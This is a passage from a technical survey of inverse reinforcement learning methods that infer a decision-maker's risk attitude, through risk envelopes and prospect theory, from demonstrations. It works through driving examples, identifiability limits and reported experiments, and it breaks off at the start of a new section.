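Some actions give the observer no information about the driver's risk envelope. A driver whose envelope runs from 0.3 to 0.8 leaves a gap of 2, where both events cost 4. Every distribution then gives an average cost of 4, so the observer can't rule any of them out.

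Other cuts are looser than they could be. Suppose the leader may also swerve, at a cost of (2 − u)². A gap of 1 now fits either a risk-neutral driver who gives braking a probability of 0.25 and never expects a swerve, or one who gives swerving a probability of 0.5 and never expects braking. The observer has to allow for the belief with the higher expected cost, and so learns only that braking has a probability of at most 0.25 throughout the envelope. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that many demonstrations produce cuts the observer already has, so they let the observer influence what the expert faces next.

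The method also cannot restore distributions once it has removed them. If the driver accidentally leaves a gap of 0.4 once, the observer concludes that q is at most 0.1 and keeps that bound even if every later gap is 1. Majumdar and colleagues mention a similar problem with experts whose risk attitude changes halfway through the demonstrations.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Singh and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations, the remaining set predicts the expert's action exactly at every state in a region. They assume that:

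- the expert acts optimally every time, in infinitely many states that come arbitrarily close to every point of the region;
- the observer knows the cost function;
- under each disturbance, the cost is strictly convex in the action, so that it curves upwards and has a single best action, and it varies continuously with the state. There is also a technical condition that rules out costs staying low for arbitrarily extreme actions.

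The proof starts from the fact that after each cut, the remaining set correctly predicts the action that produced the cut. Because costs are strictly convex, small changes in the state or the set change the best action only slightly, so correct predictions at the observed states extend to the states between them.

Strict convexity is a reasonable assumption when a driver adjusts a gap or a speed, but not when the driver chooses between a long road and a short one. Singh and colleagues leave the non-convex case open, although the remaining set still contains the true envelope in that case.

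Even when every condition holds, the theorem applies to actions and does not guarantee that the remaining set equals the envelope. In the example, the observer is left with all probabilities from 0 to 0.25, while the true envelope starts at 0.1. A risk-neutral driver who believes that braking has a probability of 0.25 would also leave a gap of 1. No number of demonstrations can distinguish these possibilities as long as only the highest probability in the envelope affects the gap.

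They give different gaps when the costs change. Suppose the driver now also loses 20 whenever the leader doesn't brake. Braking becomes the better outcome, so the worst case is the lowest probability of braking in the envelope. The driver with an envelope from 0.1 to 0.25 leaves a gap of 0.4, the risk-neutral driver still leaves 1, and the observer, whose set starts at 0, predicts no gap.

Singh and colleagues simulated a random linear system with 10 state variables, 5 control inputs, 3 possible disturbances and a known cost that was quadratic in the state and the controls. The remaining set closely matched the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations, and the error in predicted actions fell sharply within about 10. This case is favourable because setting five slopes to zero gives up to five equations for a distribution over three disturbances, which has only two free numbers. Step 1 therefore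 usually leaves a single candidate, and the cut touches the true envelope.

### Inferring the cost as well

When the observer doesn't know the cost either, both papers write it as a weighted sum of known features, with weights c(h) that are non-negative and sum to one. The average cost under a distribution v then contains products of unknowns, v(j)c(h), which would make the program non-linear. The solution is to treat each product as a single unknown,

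z(j, h) = v(j) c(h),

and to require only that the entries of z lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. The half-space method then works as before, except that it cuts down a set of matrices instead of a set of distributions. The observer can predict actions directly from the remaining set, by finding the action with the lowest worst-case cost over all the matrices in it.

Singh and colleagues also show how to recover c and v from z. The entries of v sum to one, so adding up column h of z over the disturbances gives c(h). The weights in c also sum to one, so adding up row j of z over the features gives v(j).

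This works only if z has the product form v(j)c(h). Such a matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. In a two-by-two matrix, this requires z(1,1) × z(2,2) = z(1,2) × z(2,1). A linear program cannot include this condition because it multiplies unknowns together, so the observer's set will generally contain matrices that do not correspond to any v and c.

To see what can go wrong, give the driver two cost features. Danger is (4 − u)² if the leader brakes and 0 if it doesn't. Lag is u² in either case. Suppose the driver's weights are 0.4 for danger and 0.6 for lag, and that the highest braking probability in the envelope is 0.5. The true matrix is then:

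| | Danger | Lag | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Leader doesn't brake | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Column sum | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The average cost is 0.2(4 − u)² + 0.6u², and the driver leaves a gap of 1. For an observer who doesn't know z, zero slope at that gap requires

3 z(1,1) = z(1,2) + z(2,2).

A different matrix also satisfies this equation:

| | Danger | Lag | Row sum |
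|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Leader doesn't brake | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Column sum | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The matrix has rank two, because 0.25 × 0.75 is not equal to 0 × 0. It describes a driver who cares only about danger when the leader brakes and only about lag when it doesn't, which contradicts the assumption of fixed weights. Yet its row and column sums look reasonable, and would give a braking probability of 0.25 and a danger weight of 0.25. A driver with those values would leave a gap of about 0.31, not the 1 that the observer saw.

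Singh and colleagues offer two checks. In the first, the observer computes the weights from the column sums of each corner of the remaining set, and it is a good sign if these estimates are tightly clustered. In the second, it is a good sign if every corner is close to a rank-one matrix.

In the example, the highest average cost of a gap of 1 is again 3, so the cut is 9z(1,1) + z(1,2) + z(2,2) ≤ 3. The remaining set has six corners, and their estimates of the danger weight are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1. The clustering check correctly fails. Checking only rank could have been misleading, because five of the six corners have rank one. Each of those five is a proper product of weights and probabilities, but the products are not all the same.

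More data would not help here. If the safe gap is d instead of 4, the driver leaves a gap of d/4, and the resulting cut is the same inequality multiplied by a constant. The gap depends only on the ratio of v(1)c(1) to c(2), so a danger weight of 0.4 with a braking probability of 0.5 produces the same behaviour as a weight of 0.25 with a probability of 1. The remaining set of matrices still predicts all these gaps correctly.

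The ambiguity would be resolved by observing one gap that the driver chose when certain the leader would brake. That gap would equal 4c(1), which is 1.6 if the danger weight is 0.4 and 1 if it is 0.25.

Singh and colleagues tested the procedure on the same kind of linear system as before, with a cost made of three random quadratic features. After 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly near the true weights, and the recovered risk envelope was close to the true one. So cost and risk attitude can be separated when the features are varied enough, though in this test the simulated expert was also perfectly optimal and the observer had exactly the right features.

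### What the features and weights assume

Fixing the sum of the weights at one rules out the degenerate cost of zero everywhere, and it is harmless in the one-step method because the scale of the cost doesn't matter there. Requiring non-negative weights means assuming the observer already knows whether each feature is good or bad, which excludes the driver who wants to crash. These are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

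The choice of features matters more. Section 2 showed that stretching the reward can be hard to distinguish from a change in risk attitude. A weighted sum of fixed features allows only a few kinds of stretching, and anything the features cannot express must appear in the envelope. In the first example, suppose that braking actually costs the driver 3(4 − u)², three times what the observer thinks. A risk-neutral driver who correctly believes that braking has probability 0.1 would then leave a gap of 1. The observer would again allow probabilities up to 0.25, and could wrongly conclude that the driver is risk-averse.

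### Planning over several steps

Driving takes more than one decision, so Majumdar and colleagues use what they call the prepare-react model. A new disturbance arrives every N time steps and stays constant until the next one. Before it arrives, the expert prepares by moving to a state that allows them to cope with whatever happens. Afterwards, the expert reacts to the disturbance that occurred. Everything apart from the disturbance is deterministic.

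This structure gives the observer the sure choices that the two-by-two example lacked. The expert faces no risk during the react phase, so Majumdar and colleagues estimate the cost weights from that phase alone with an ordinary risk-neutral method. They then use these weights to calculate how the expert would have reacted to the disturbances that didn't happen. Once they know the costs of all the possible reactions, they can narrow the envelope based on how the expert prepared. The separation requires the expert to have the same cost function in both phases and to know, while reacting, that no new disturbance is about to arrive.

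Their expert looks ahead to only one disturbance. Singh and colleagues extend this to several disturbances by nesting the risk measure. The expert assesses the last event first, adds the result to the cost of the stage before it, and then assesses that sum, using the same envelope each time. Applying the risk measure once to the total cost can give a different result. Suppose a driver uses CVaR at α = 0.25 and makes two independent trips, each with a 25 per cent chance of an accident costing 10. The nested assessment is 10 for each trip, or 20 in all, as if both accidents were certain, while CVaR of the total cost is only 12.5. An observer who assumes the wrong method will misjudge α.

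The longer horizon also breaks the half-space method. The reactions that the observer never sees now include plans for later disturbances, which depend on the unknown envelope, and the optimality conditions are no longer linear. Singh and colleagues replace them with a statistical model:

- They describe the envelope by a fixed set of flat boundaries and learn only how far each one moves inwards.
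- They let the expert choose from a short list of typical manoeuvres, with the probability of each proportional to exp(−β × assessed cost).
- They search for the weights and boundaries that make the observed manoeuvres most likely.

They acknowledge that this gives up both guarantees, so the fitted envelope may not contain the true one and the convergence theorem no longer applies. The search can also stop at a local optimum.

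Fixing the sum of the weights is no longer harmless in this version. The search covers only the weights and the boundaries, so the researchers have to set the noise parameter β separately. As Section 4 explained, a wrong noise level leaves CVaR's α unaffected only if the scale of the cost can adjust. The fixed sum prevents this, so part of the error can end up in the weights or the envelope.

The prepare-react model is narrower than a general Markov decision process. The disturbances come from a short known list, at regular times, and the expert's actions do not affect their probabilities. For example, a driver who hangs back is safer if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but the model assumes that hanging back does not change how likely the braking is. The expert also looks only one or two disturbances ahead before planning again. But the model can handle continuous positions and speeds, which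 much of the theory in earlier sections does not cover.

### The driving experiments

Majumdar and colleagues first tested their method on ten people playing a driving game with a joystick. Participants had to stay close behind an erratic leader without passing it. Every two seconds the game set the leader's speed to one of five settings, and a bar on the screen counted down to the next change. The researchers fitted each person's cost and envelope to one minute of driving and predicted the next minute.

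They compared their predictions with those of a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for eight of the ten participants, by about 30 per cent in the best case. But for one of the others its error was 11.6, against 5.6 for the risk-neutral model. This person's inferred envelope covered almost every possible distribution, which the researchers took as a sign that they had too little data. Averaged over all ten participants, the errors were almost the same, at 5.85 and 5.96.

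Singh and colleagues repeated the study with ten participants in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the leader did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice, each drove for about a minute to train the models and another to test them. The cost had six features, including being too close to the leader, being too far behind it and changing acceleration abruptly. The envelope set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre.

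This time the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for all ten participants. The improvement over the risk-neutral model ranged from 2.6 to 22 per cent and averaged about 11 per cent. Singh and colleagues describe three participants in detail:

| Participant | Inferred envelope | Improvement in predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, acceleration unlikely | 22.0% |
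| 5 | Braking very unlikely, wide range for acceleration | 13.3% |
| 4 | No clear bias and little spread | 2.6% |

Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average, and participant 4 about three. For participant 2, the risk-sensitive model did worse than the risk-neutral one at a few moments when the cars were far apart, and Singh and colleagues attributed some of these errors to overfitting. When the cars were close, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the participant would brake, with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model favoured manoeuvres that would have brought the cars even closer.

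The risk-neutral model is a special case of the risk-sensitive one, so a better fit to the training minute would have been weak evidence for the risk-sensitive model. Its better predictions for a separate minute are evidence that the risk-neutral model was missing something. Singh and colleagues argue that the difference was not just a matter of cost, because both models inferred similar cost weights for participant 2, yet the risk-sensitive model predicted much better.

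But the missing element may have been participants' beliefs about the probabilities rather than their risk attitude. A risk-averse person never assesses an uncertain cost below its true average, so the envelope of someone who is risk-averse and knows the true probabilities must contain those probabilities. Participant 2's inferred envelope does not, because the probability of braking is at least 0.5 throughout it and the true value was 0.3. If that estimate is roughly right, this person overestimated the probability of braking, whatever their attitude to risk. The natural comparison would have been a risk-neutral model with probabilities fitted to each participant, but Singh and colleagues compared their method only with a model that used the true probabilities.

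The experiment shows how much the inferred cost can depend on the assumed risk attitude. For participant 5, the risk-sensitive model inferred a weight of 0.64 on being too far behind and 0.07 on being too close, while the risk-neutral model inferred 0.23 and 0.19. The participant's true weights are unknown, so we can't tell which estimates are closer.

A test under new conditions would have been more informative about this. The leader followed the same probabilities in the training and test minutes, and an incorrect split between cost and envelope can still predict well when conditions stay the same. If the leader had started braking half as often, or if the researchers had told the participants the true probabilities, a driver with a mistaken belief would have driven differently from one with a real aversion to risk.

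### Related and later methods

Other researchers simplify the problem by fixing one of the unknowns. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Li, 2016) takes the losses as known and looks for the risk function closest to an initial guess, among those that would make the observed decisions optimal. The risk function can be any that satisfies a few general axioms. Li can guarantee convergence to the true risk function only by also asking the decision-maker to compare pairs of uncertain losses, which gives more information than a record of best choices.

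Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study power system operators who plan for the worst case over all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution. They estimate only that distance, using the operators' schedules. With the shape of that set of distributions fixed in advance, they can prove that the estimate is unique and state exactly when it equals the true value.

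*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), which studies learning rewards from stated preferences, likewise found lower regret when the learner's model of risk matched the simulated person's.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) fixes the risk attitude and learns a distribution of rewards for each action in each state, rather than a single value. In one test, a simulated risk-averse agent chose a goal with a reliable reward over one with a variable reward in nine of ten demonstrations, and the method correctly inferred that the other goal's reward was variable. In simulated robot tasks with rare, large penalties, the method also came much closer to a risk-averse expert's performance than two risk-neutral methods did.

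Wu and colleagues set the risk measure in advance, usually as CVaR at α = 0.05, and leave learning it to future work. They report that their results are not sensitive to this choice as long as it is not too far from the expert's real attitude, and they do not claim to recover a unique reward. The variability they infer must still depend on α. Suppose an animal is indifferent between a place that always gives a reward of 1 and one where the reward is normally distributed with mean 2. An observer who assumes α = 0.05 would infer a standard deviation of about 0.48 for the second place, and one who assumes α = 0.25 would infer about 0.79.

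## What do prospect-theory methods infer from demonstrations?

Many people buy lottery tickets for the money, and the same people may also buy insurance. An expert who maximizes CVaR and knows the odds would not buy an ordinary ticket for the money, but prospect theory can describe both habits in one person. Kahneman and Tversky published the theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. It needs several parameters to describe both habits, and a different reward can replace most of them.

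### The parts of the theory

Prospect theory starts from a reference point y₀, which separates gains from losses. A value function then gives how good or bad each outcome feels:

v(y) = (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains,

v(y) = −κ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses.

The exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ set the curvature. If they are below 1, the second €100 matters less than the first, whether the person wins it or loses it. This makes the person risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. The factor κ sets loss aversion. If κ is above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, though if the exponents differ, this is guaranteed only for sizes near 1. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) stresses that loss aversion and curvature are distinct, and a person can have either without the other.

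The remaining part is probability weighting. A common formula is

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η),

with η between 0 and 1. At η = 1, people use the true probabilities. At η = 0.5, a chance of 0.1 counts as about 0.20 and a chance of 0.9 as about 0.59. The cumulative version applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given gain, or at least as badly as a given loss, and takes differences to get the weight of each outcome. Without this step, the theory would sometimes predict that people choose an option that is plainly worse.

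Suppose the driver treats the long road's return of −4 as the reference point. The long road then has a value of 0, and the short road offers a gain of 2 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 8 with probability 0.1. With no curvature and no probability weighting, the short road's value is 1.8 − 0.8κ, so the driver takes the long road if κ is above 2.25. Adding probability weighting with η = 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.75, so even a driver who feels losses less than gains (κ between 0.75 and 1) may take the long road.

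If the reference point is a return of 0 instead, every outcome is a loss, so loss aversion multiplies the value of both roads by the same κ and doesn't affect the choice. With ζ₋ = 0.5 and no probability weighting, the short road has a value of about −1.6κ and the long road −2κ, so this driver takes the short road however large κ is. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which fits prospect theory to choices made by language models, likewise notes that experiments need gambles that mix gains and losses to identify loss aversion, because choices among gains alone or losses alone cannot identify it.

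### What an unknown reward can absorb

Adding 5 to every outcome's reward and to the reference point leaves every gain and loss the same size, so an observer who doesn't know the zero of the reward can't know the reference point either. In expected utility theory, the zero is only a convention. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), for example, removes the ambiguity about scale and shift by fixing the utilities of the endpoints in advance. In prospect theory, this would still leave open where losses begin. Many methods set the reference point y₀ to 0. When the reward's zero is unknown, this amounts to assuming which outcomes the expert experiences as losses.

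A change in the curvature of v can offset a change in the shape of the reward. In a one-step choice, the reward affects behavior only through v(r), as with any utility function, so squaring the reward of every gain and halving ζ₊ leaves behavior unchanged.

The fitted κ can also depend on the unit of reward. If the exponents are equal, multiplying all rewards by k multiplies every value by the same factor, and a change in the assumed noise level can cancel this. But if the exponents differ, gains and losses grow at different rates, and the behaviour stays the same only if κ changes to κ k^(ζ₊ − ζ₋). Suppose someone has κ = 2, ζ₊ = 0.7 and ζ₋ = 0.9. If an observer records the same rewards in a unit 100 times smaller, κ becomes about 0.8. The same choices therefore look loss-averse in the original unit and the opposite in the smaller one. This makes a fitted κ hard to interpret unless the exponents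 are equal or the unit has some special meaning.

Loss aversion can also be hard to distinguish from noise in people's choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits one version of prospect theory with a loss-aversion coefficient and another with separate noise levels for gains and losses, using the ratio of the two as a proxy for loss aversion. If someone chooses more consistently among losses than among gains, losses may matter more to them, or they may think harder when they stand to lose something.

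Probability weighting is easier to separate from reward, because an observer can vary a probability while keeping the outcomes the same. Some ambiguity remains if each gamble offers a single prize or nothing, because the value of such a gamble is w(p)v(x), and squaring both w and v doesn't change how these gambles rank. Gambles with two different prizes remove this ambiguity.

### Ratliff and Mazumdar's method

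Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, brought these value functions into sequential problems. They model the expert as a risk-sensitive version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state. After every step, it calculates the temporal difference,

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

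where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. This is positive if the step went better than the estimate and negative if it went worse. Ordinary Q-learning then moves the estimate by a small fraction of δ. In the risk-sensitive version, the estimate moves by a small fraction of v(δ) − v₀, where v is the value function and v₀ is a constant called the acceptance level.

The estimates settle where the average of v(δ) equals v₀ for every state and action. For the driver, with v₀ = 0 and no curvature, the short road's Q solves

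0.9 (−2 − Q) = 0.1 κ (Q + 12).

At κ = 1 this gives −3, the ordinary average. At κ = 2.25 it gives −4, the same as the long road.

A loss in this model is a result worse than the expert's own estimate. A large but certain cost is not a loss, because the estimate already includes it. In an endless task with discounting, the reference point y₀ also has no effect on behaviour as long as the acceptance level v₀ stays fixed. Moving y₀ is equivalent to subtracting a constant from every reward, which shifts all the Q values equally and leaves every δ the same. Ratliff and Mazumdar set both y₀ and v₀ to zero, and remark that either can be recentred there without loss of generality. Their later journal version (2019) lists estimating both as an open problem, but in endless tasks like their grid world, behaviour could reveal at most the acceptance level.

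The usual prospect-theory value function causes a numerical problem. If an exponent is below 1, the curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, and temporal differences are often close to that point once the estimates are good. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore shift the curve slightly:

v(y) = k₊ (y + ε)^ζ₊ − k₊ ε^ζ₊ for gains,

with a matching formula, using k₋ and ζ₋, for losses. Here κ = k₋/k₊, and ε is a small positive number. With ζ₊ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the slope at the reference point is 5k₊ instead of infinite. This function is Lipschitz on any bounded range, meaning that its slope has a limit, and they prove that the learning algorithm converges with it when rewards are bounded.

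To fit the model to demonstrations, an observer repeats these steps:

1. Calculate Q for the current parameters.
2. Turn Q into a policy in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/λ).
3. Measure how badly this policy fits, using the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions.
4. Work out how the fit would change with each parameter, and move the parameters in the direction that improves it.

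The difficult step is the last, because changing a parameter changes Q in every state. Let φ(s, a) be the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to a parameter θ. Differentiating the condition that the average of v(δ) equals v₀ gives

φ(s, a) = E[∂v/∂θ + γ v′(δ) φ(s′, a*)] / E[v′(δ)],

where a* is the best action in the next state. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that an observer can solve this by starting from a guess and updating it repeatedly, much as one calculates Q itself. The search may still stop at a local optimum, so they start it from five random points and keep the best result.

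The observer must know the reward and the dynamics, so the method addresses the first of Lazzati and Metelli's three problems, in which the reward is given and the risk attitude is unknown. The theory allows the discount factor and the noise level to be unknown too, but the experiments fix them at γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.25 and leave out probability weighting. Only k₊, k₋, ζ₊ and ζ₋ remain, and the observer can't determine all four from behaviour. With v₀ = 0, doubling both k₊ and k₋ doubles v everywhere, so the average of v(δ) is still zero at the same Q. The observer can therefore learn at most the two exponents and the ratio k₋/k₊.

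### What the simulations tested

Ratliff and Mazumdar's main test was a grid world with eight directions of movement. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the others with probability 0.01. Final squares gave a reward of either +1 or −1. Of the other squares, dark ones gave −0.1 and the rest +0.1. Different value functions led the simulated agents to take five different routes, from one that was risk-seeking over gains to one that strongly avoided losses.

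They measured success by the total variation distance between the agent's policy and the policy under the fitted value function, averaged over the states. This distance is the share of action probability assigned to the wrong actions. In the table, the first three rows give the range over the five routes, with 1,000 trajectories for each. The last three rows come from a single agent with κ = 2, ζ₊ = 0.7 and ζ₋ = 0.9, and use 10,000 samples of its behaviour.

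| Agent's value function | Fitted value function | Distance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect | Prospect | 0.015 to 0.047 |
| Lipschitz version | Lipschitz version | 0.010 to 0.013 |
| Exponential | Exponential | 0.0003 to 0.0022 |
| Prospect | Prospect | 0.015 |
| Prospect | Lipschitz version | 0.015 |
| Prospect | Exponential | 0.054 |

The distance shrank roughly with the square root of the number of trajectories, as their theory predicts.

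These results show that the method can reproduce behaviour, but they give little evidence about whether it recovers the value function. Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the fitted function matched the true one for the exponential agents, which have a single parameter. For the prospect agents they compare only policies, which can match even when the value function is wrong. The agent in the last row of the table was risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. An exponential function cannot represent this because it curves the same way everywhere, yet the fitted one still led to the agent's most likely route.

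Their other example used real prices and travel times for a ride-sharing trip in Washington, D.C., at 5 a.m. Every three minutes, a rider saw a price multiplier between 1.0 and 2.2 and chose to wait or ride. The multiplier stayed the same for the next period with probability 0.876 at its lowest value and 0.552 at its highest. Waiting carried a fixed penalty, and satisfaction from the ride fell over time. The distance between the true and fitted policies was again small, at 0.006 to 0.013 for prospect value functions.

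The riders were simulated, though, and the researchers chose how much each rider enjoyed the trip and disliked waiting. More loss-averse riders were more likely to take the ride at every price and time, but a rider who simply hates waiting would also ride sooner. With real riders, an observer would have to know how much they dislike waiting before inferring loss aversion from early bookings.

### Yellow lights and unstable towers

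Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested whether prospect theory could help robots predict real people. They asked 30 online participants to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, while driving on risked a $500 ticket. Most participants chose to stop even when the light would turn red only 5 per cent of the time, even though driving on was then the better choice on average.

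Kwon and colleagues compared prospect theory with a noisily rational model, in which people choose options with higher expected rewards more often. Unlike prospect theory, the noisily rational model can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward. Prospect theory fitted the choices much better when the risk was low. When the light turned red 95 per cent of the time, stopping had the higher expected reward and the two models fitted the choices about equally well.

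They then had people and a robot arm stack cups together. A stable tower was worth 20 points for certain, while an unstable one was worth 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower, as did participants in 75 per cent of laboratory trials. The ten laboratory participants finished sooner with a robot that used prospect theory, because it got in their way less often.

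This is good evidence that the model makes useful predictions, but weak evidence about why people chose the stable tower. Without probability weighting, the value function favours the stable tower once ζ₊ is just below 0.97. With η = 0.5, a 20 per cent chance counts as about 25 per cent, and ζ₊ has to be below about 0.84. A risk-neutral person could also choose the stable tower if seeing a tower collapse bothered them as much as losing 1.25 points, because the unstable tower would then be no better. Kwon and colleagues assume that the points are the whole reward, and they acknowledge that the robot must be given the rewards and probabilities in advance.

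Their model also has more parameters than the noisily rational one, and in these two studies they tested both models on the same choices used to fit them. In a further experiment, 17 players each navigated two mazes, knowing there was a 5 per cent chance that a different set of rewards applied. This was a stronger test because Kwon and colleagues fitted each player's parameters on one maze and predicted their behaviour in the other. Prospect theory again did better.

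In the test maze, 12 of the 17 players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. But 15 of the 17 turned down a path that gave 1.6 points with a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, and chose one that was worse on average, which gave 0.9 with a 5 per cent chance of 0.1 more. Both choices make sense to someone who treats a 5 per cent chance as 8 per cent or more and is otherwise risk-neutral. A utility function could also explain them, but it would have to favour risk for large gains and avoid it for losses. Some players may also have miscalculated, since they had two minutes for each maze.

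### Learning the reward first

In real traffic, nobody hands the observer a list of points. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, used recordings of 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout, where one driver had to decide whether to merge ahead of another or wait. They separated the unknowns by learning them in stages:

1. From stretches of driving that involved no such decision, they learned how drivers weigh speed, acceleration, jerkiness and safety, using an ordinary risk-neutral method.
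2. They used these weights to calculate how good it would be to wait, to merge if the other car yielded, and to merge and then have to brake.
3. They estimated the chance that the other car would yield from the difference between the two cars' arrival times.
4. They fitted ζ₊ and η to the drivers' decisions.

Sun and colleagues estimated ζ₊ ≈ 0.98, which makes the drivers' value function almost linear. They also estimated η ≈ 0.67, so the drivers treated a 10 per cent chance as about 17 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 76 per cent. Loss aversion played no part in the model because the researchers set the reference point at zero and treated every outcome as a gain.

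The staged approach resembles the prepare-react method of Majumdar and colleagues, who also learned the cost from moments without risk. It works if drivers have the same reward in both situations and if the noise in their steering is comparable to the noise in their decisions. The estimate of η also depends on the formula for the chance of yielding, which gives about 10 per cent when the merging car would arrive 2.2 seconds after the other. A driver who weights probabilities correctly but thinks the chance at that gap is 17 per cent would make the same decision as one who accepts the 10 per cent but overweights it. As printed, the model also attaches the weight for yielding to the outcome in which the other car does not yield. This is presumably a misprint, but the meaning of η depends on whether it is.

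The model predicted 95 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for a rule based only on arrival times. A neural network reached 97 per cent when the test included moments from the same encounters it had trained on, and 65 per cent on new encounters. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of prospect theory, because Sun and colleagues did not test a version with the same learned reward but without curvature or weighting. The fitted ζ₊ was very close to 1, which suggests that curvature, at least, contributed little.

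### Learning the reward and the weighting together

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, went further and inferred both the reward and the probability weighting from the same demonstrations. In their simulation, two people had to leave a room by different doors without colliding, and the only uncertainty was what the other person would do. They reasoned about each other to a limited depth. A level-1 person assumed that the other would accommodate them, and a level-2 person assumed that the other was at level 1. From 100 pairs of trajectories, the method had to infer 25 reward weights for each person, the probability-weighting parameter η and each person's level.

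The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.87 and 0.89, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for a risk-neutral method. The observer identified the reasoning level correctly in 86 per cent of cases for one person and 92 per cent for the other. The risk-neutral method modelled neither risk attitude nor limited reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from modelling risk.

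Joint inference worked here partly because Tian and colleagues fixed the parts of the model that are easiest to confuse with the reward. The observer knew the curvature (ζ₊ = 0.7) and the noise level. All the rewards were at least 1 and the reference point was 0, so there were no losses and no loss aversion to infer. That left only the weighting to infer alongside the reward, and the two affect behaviour differently because the other person's likely actions vary from one situation to the next. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the observer assumed the wrong curvature.

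That assumption matters more in this model than in most. At every step, the power function applies to the current reward plus the value of everything that follows, so it affects even choices that involve no risk. Ignoring discounting, rewards of 1 then 16 and rewards of 7 then 10 have the same total. But the model ranks the second sequence higher, because 7 + 10^0.7 ≈ 12.0 is greater than 1 + 16^0.7 ≈ 8.0. Curvature makes the simulated people impatient as well as risk-averse, and an observer could mistake one for the other.

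Later work with real people has also fixed the reward's unit. In the pilot study *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), participants decided whether to compensate for a robot disturbance that occurred with one of five probabilities. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant. They measured the effort of compensating relative to one unit of reward or loss, which helped identify the other parameters. They also restricted each parameter to a plausible range.

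### The trade-off method

Decision theorists have a way to measure the value function without knowing how a person weights probabilities. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published it in 1996 as the trade-off method. The observer chooses a probability p, two small prizes, say €1 and €4, and a larger prize of €9 to start from. The observer then looks for an amount x₁ that makes the person indifferent between these gambles:

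- x₁ with probability p, and otherwise €1;
- €9 with probability p, and otherwise €4.

Next, the observer puts x₁ in place of the €9 and looks for an amount x₂ that makes the person indifferent again. Under prospect theory, the first indifference means that

w(p) [v(x₁) − v(9)] = (1 − w(p)) [v(4) − v(1)].

The second has the same right-hand side, so v(x₂) − v(x₁) must equal v(x₁) − v(9). Repeating the procedure gives a series of amounts equally spaced in value.

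Suppose v is the square root and p is one-half. If the person weights the probability correctly, the series is 9, 16, 25, 36. If they treat one-half as one-third, the series is 9, 25, 49, 81. The square roots are equally spaced in both cases, so the observer finds the shape of v. The method also works if the person has a false belief about p, as long as the belief stays the same. Once the observer knows v, the observer can find w(p) from the sure amount that the person considers as good as a gamble.

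This is the ruler method of Section 2 applied to the branches of a gamble instead of steps in time, so the outcomes are equally spaced in v(r) instead of in reward. An observer who could use both methods could separate the value function from reward. If 9, 16 and 25 are equally spaced in value but 9, 16 and 23 are equally spaced in reward, the value function itself is curved.

Demonstrations rarely provide the necessary comparisons. Like the ruler method, this method needs exact indifference, and each question depends on the previous answer, so errors accumulate. All the prizes must also be on the same side of the reference point. Most importantly, the outcomes have to change while the probabilities stay the same. At the roundabout, a smaller gap between the cars makes the other driver less likely to yield and also makes the merging driver brake harder if the other driver doesn't yield. An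 observer therefore sees the probability and the outcome change together, and cannot hold one fixed to measure the effect of the other.

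## What can be learned when the reward or the risk attitude is already known?

The observer at the roundabout had too few decisions to infer all the unknowns. The problem is easier if the observer already knows either the reward or the risk attitude. In a game played for money, for instance, the observer can often reasonably treat the money as the reward and infer only the risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli call this task utility learning. Their expert maximises E[U(G)], and in the basic version of the problem the observer knows the reward, the dynamics and the expert's whole policy.

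### Choices that depend on reward already earned

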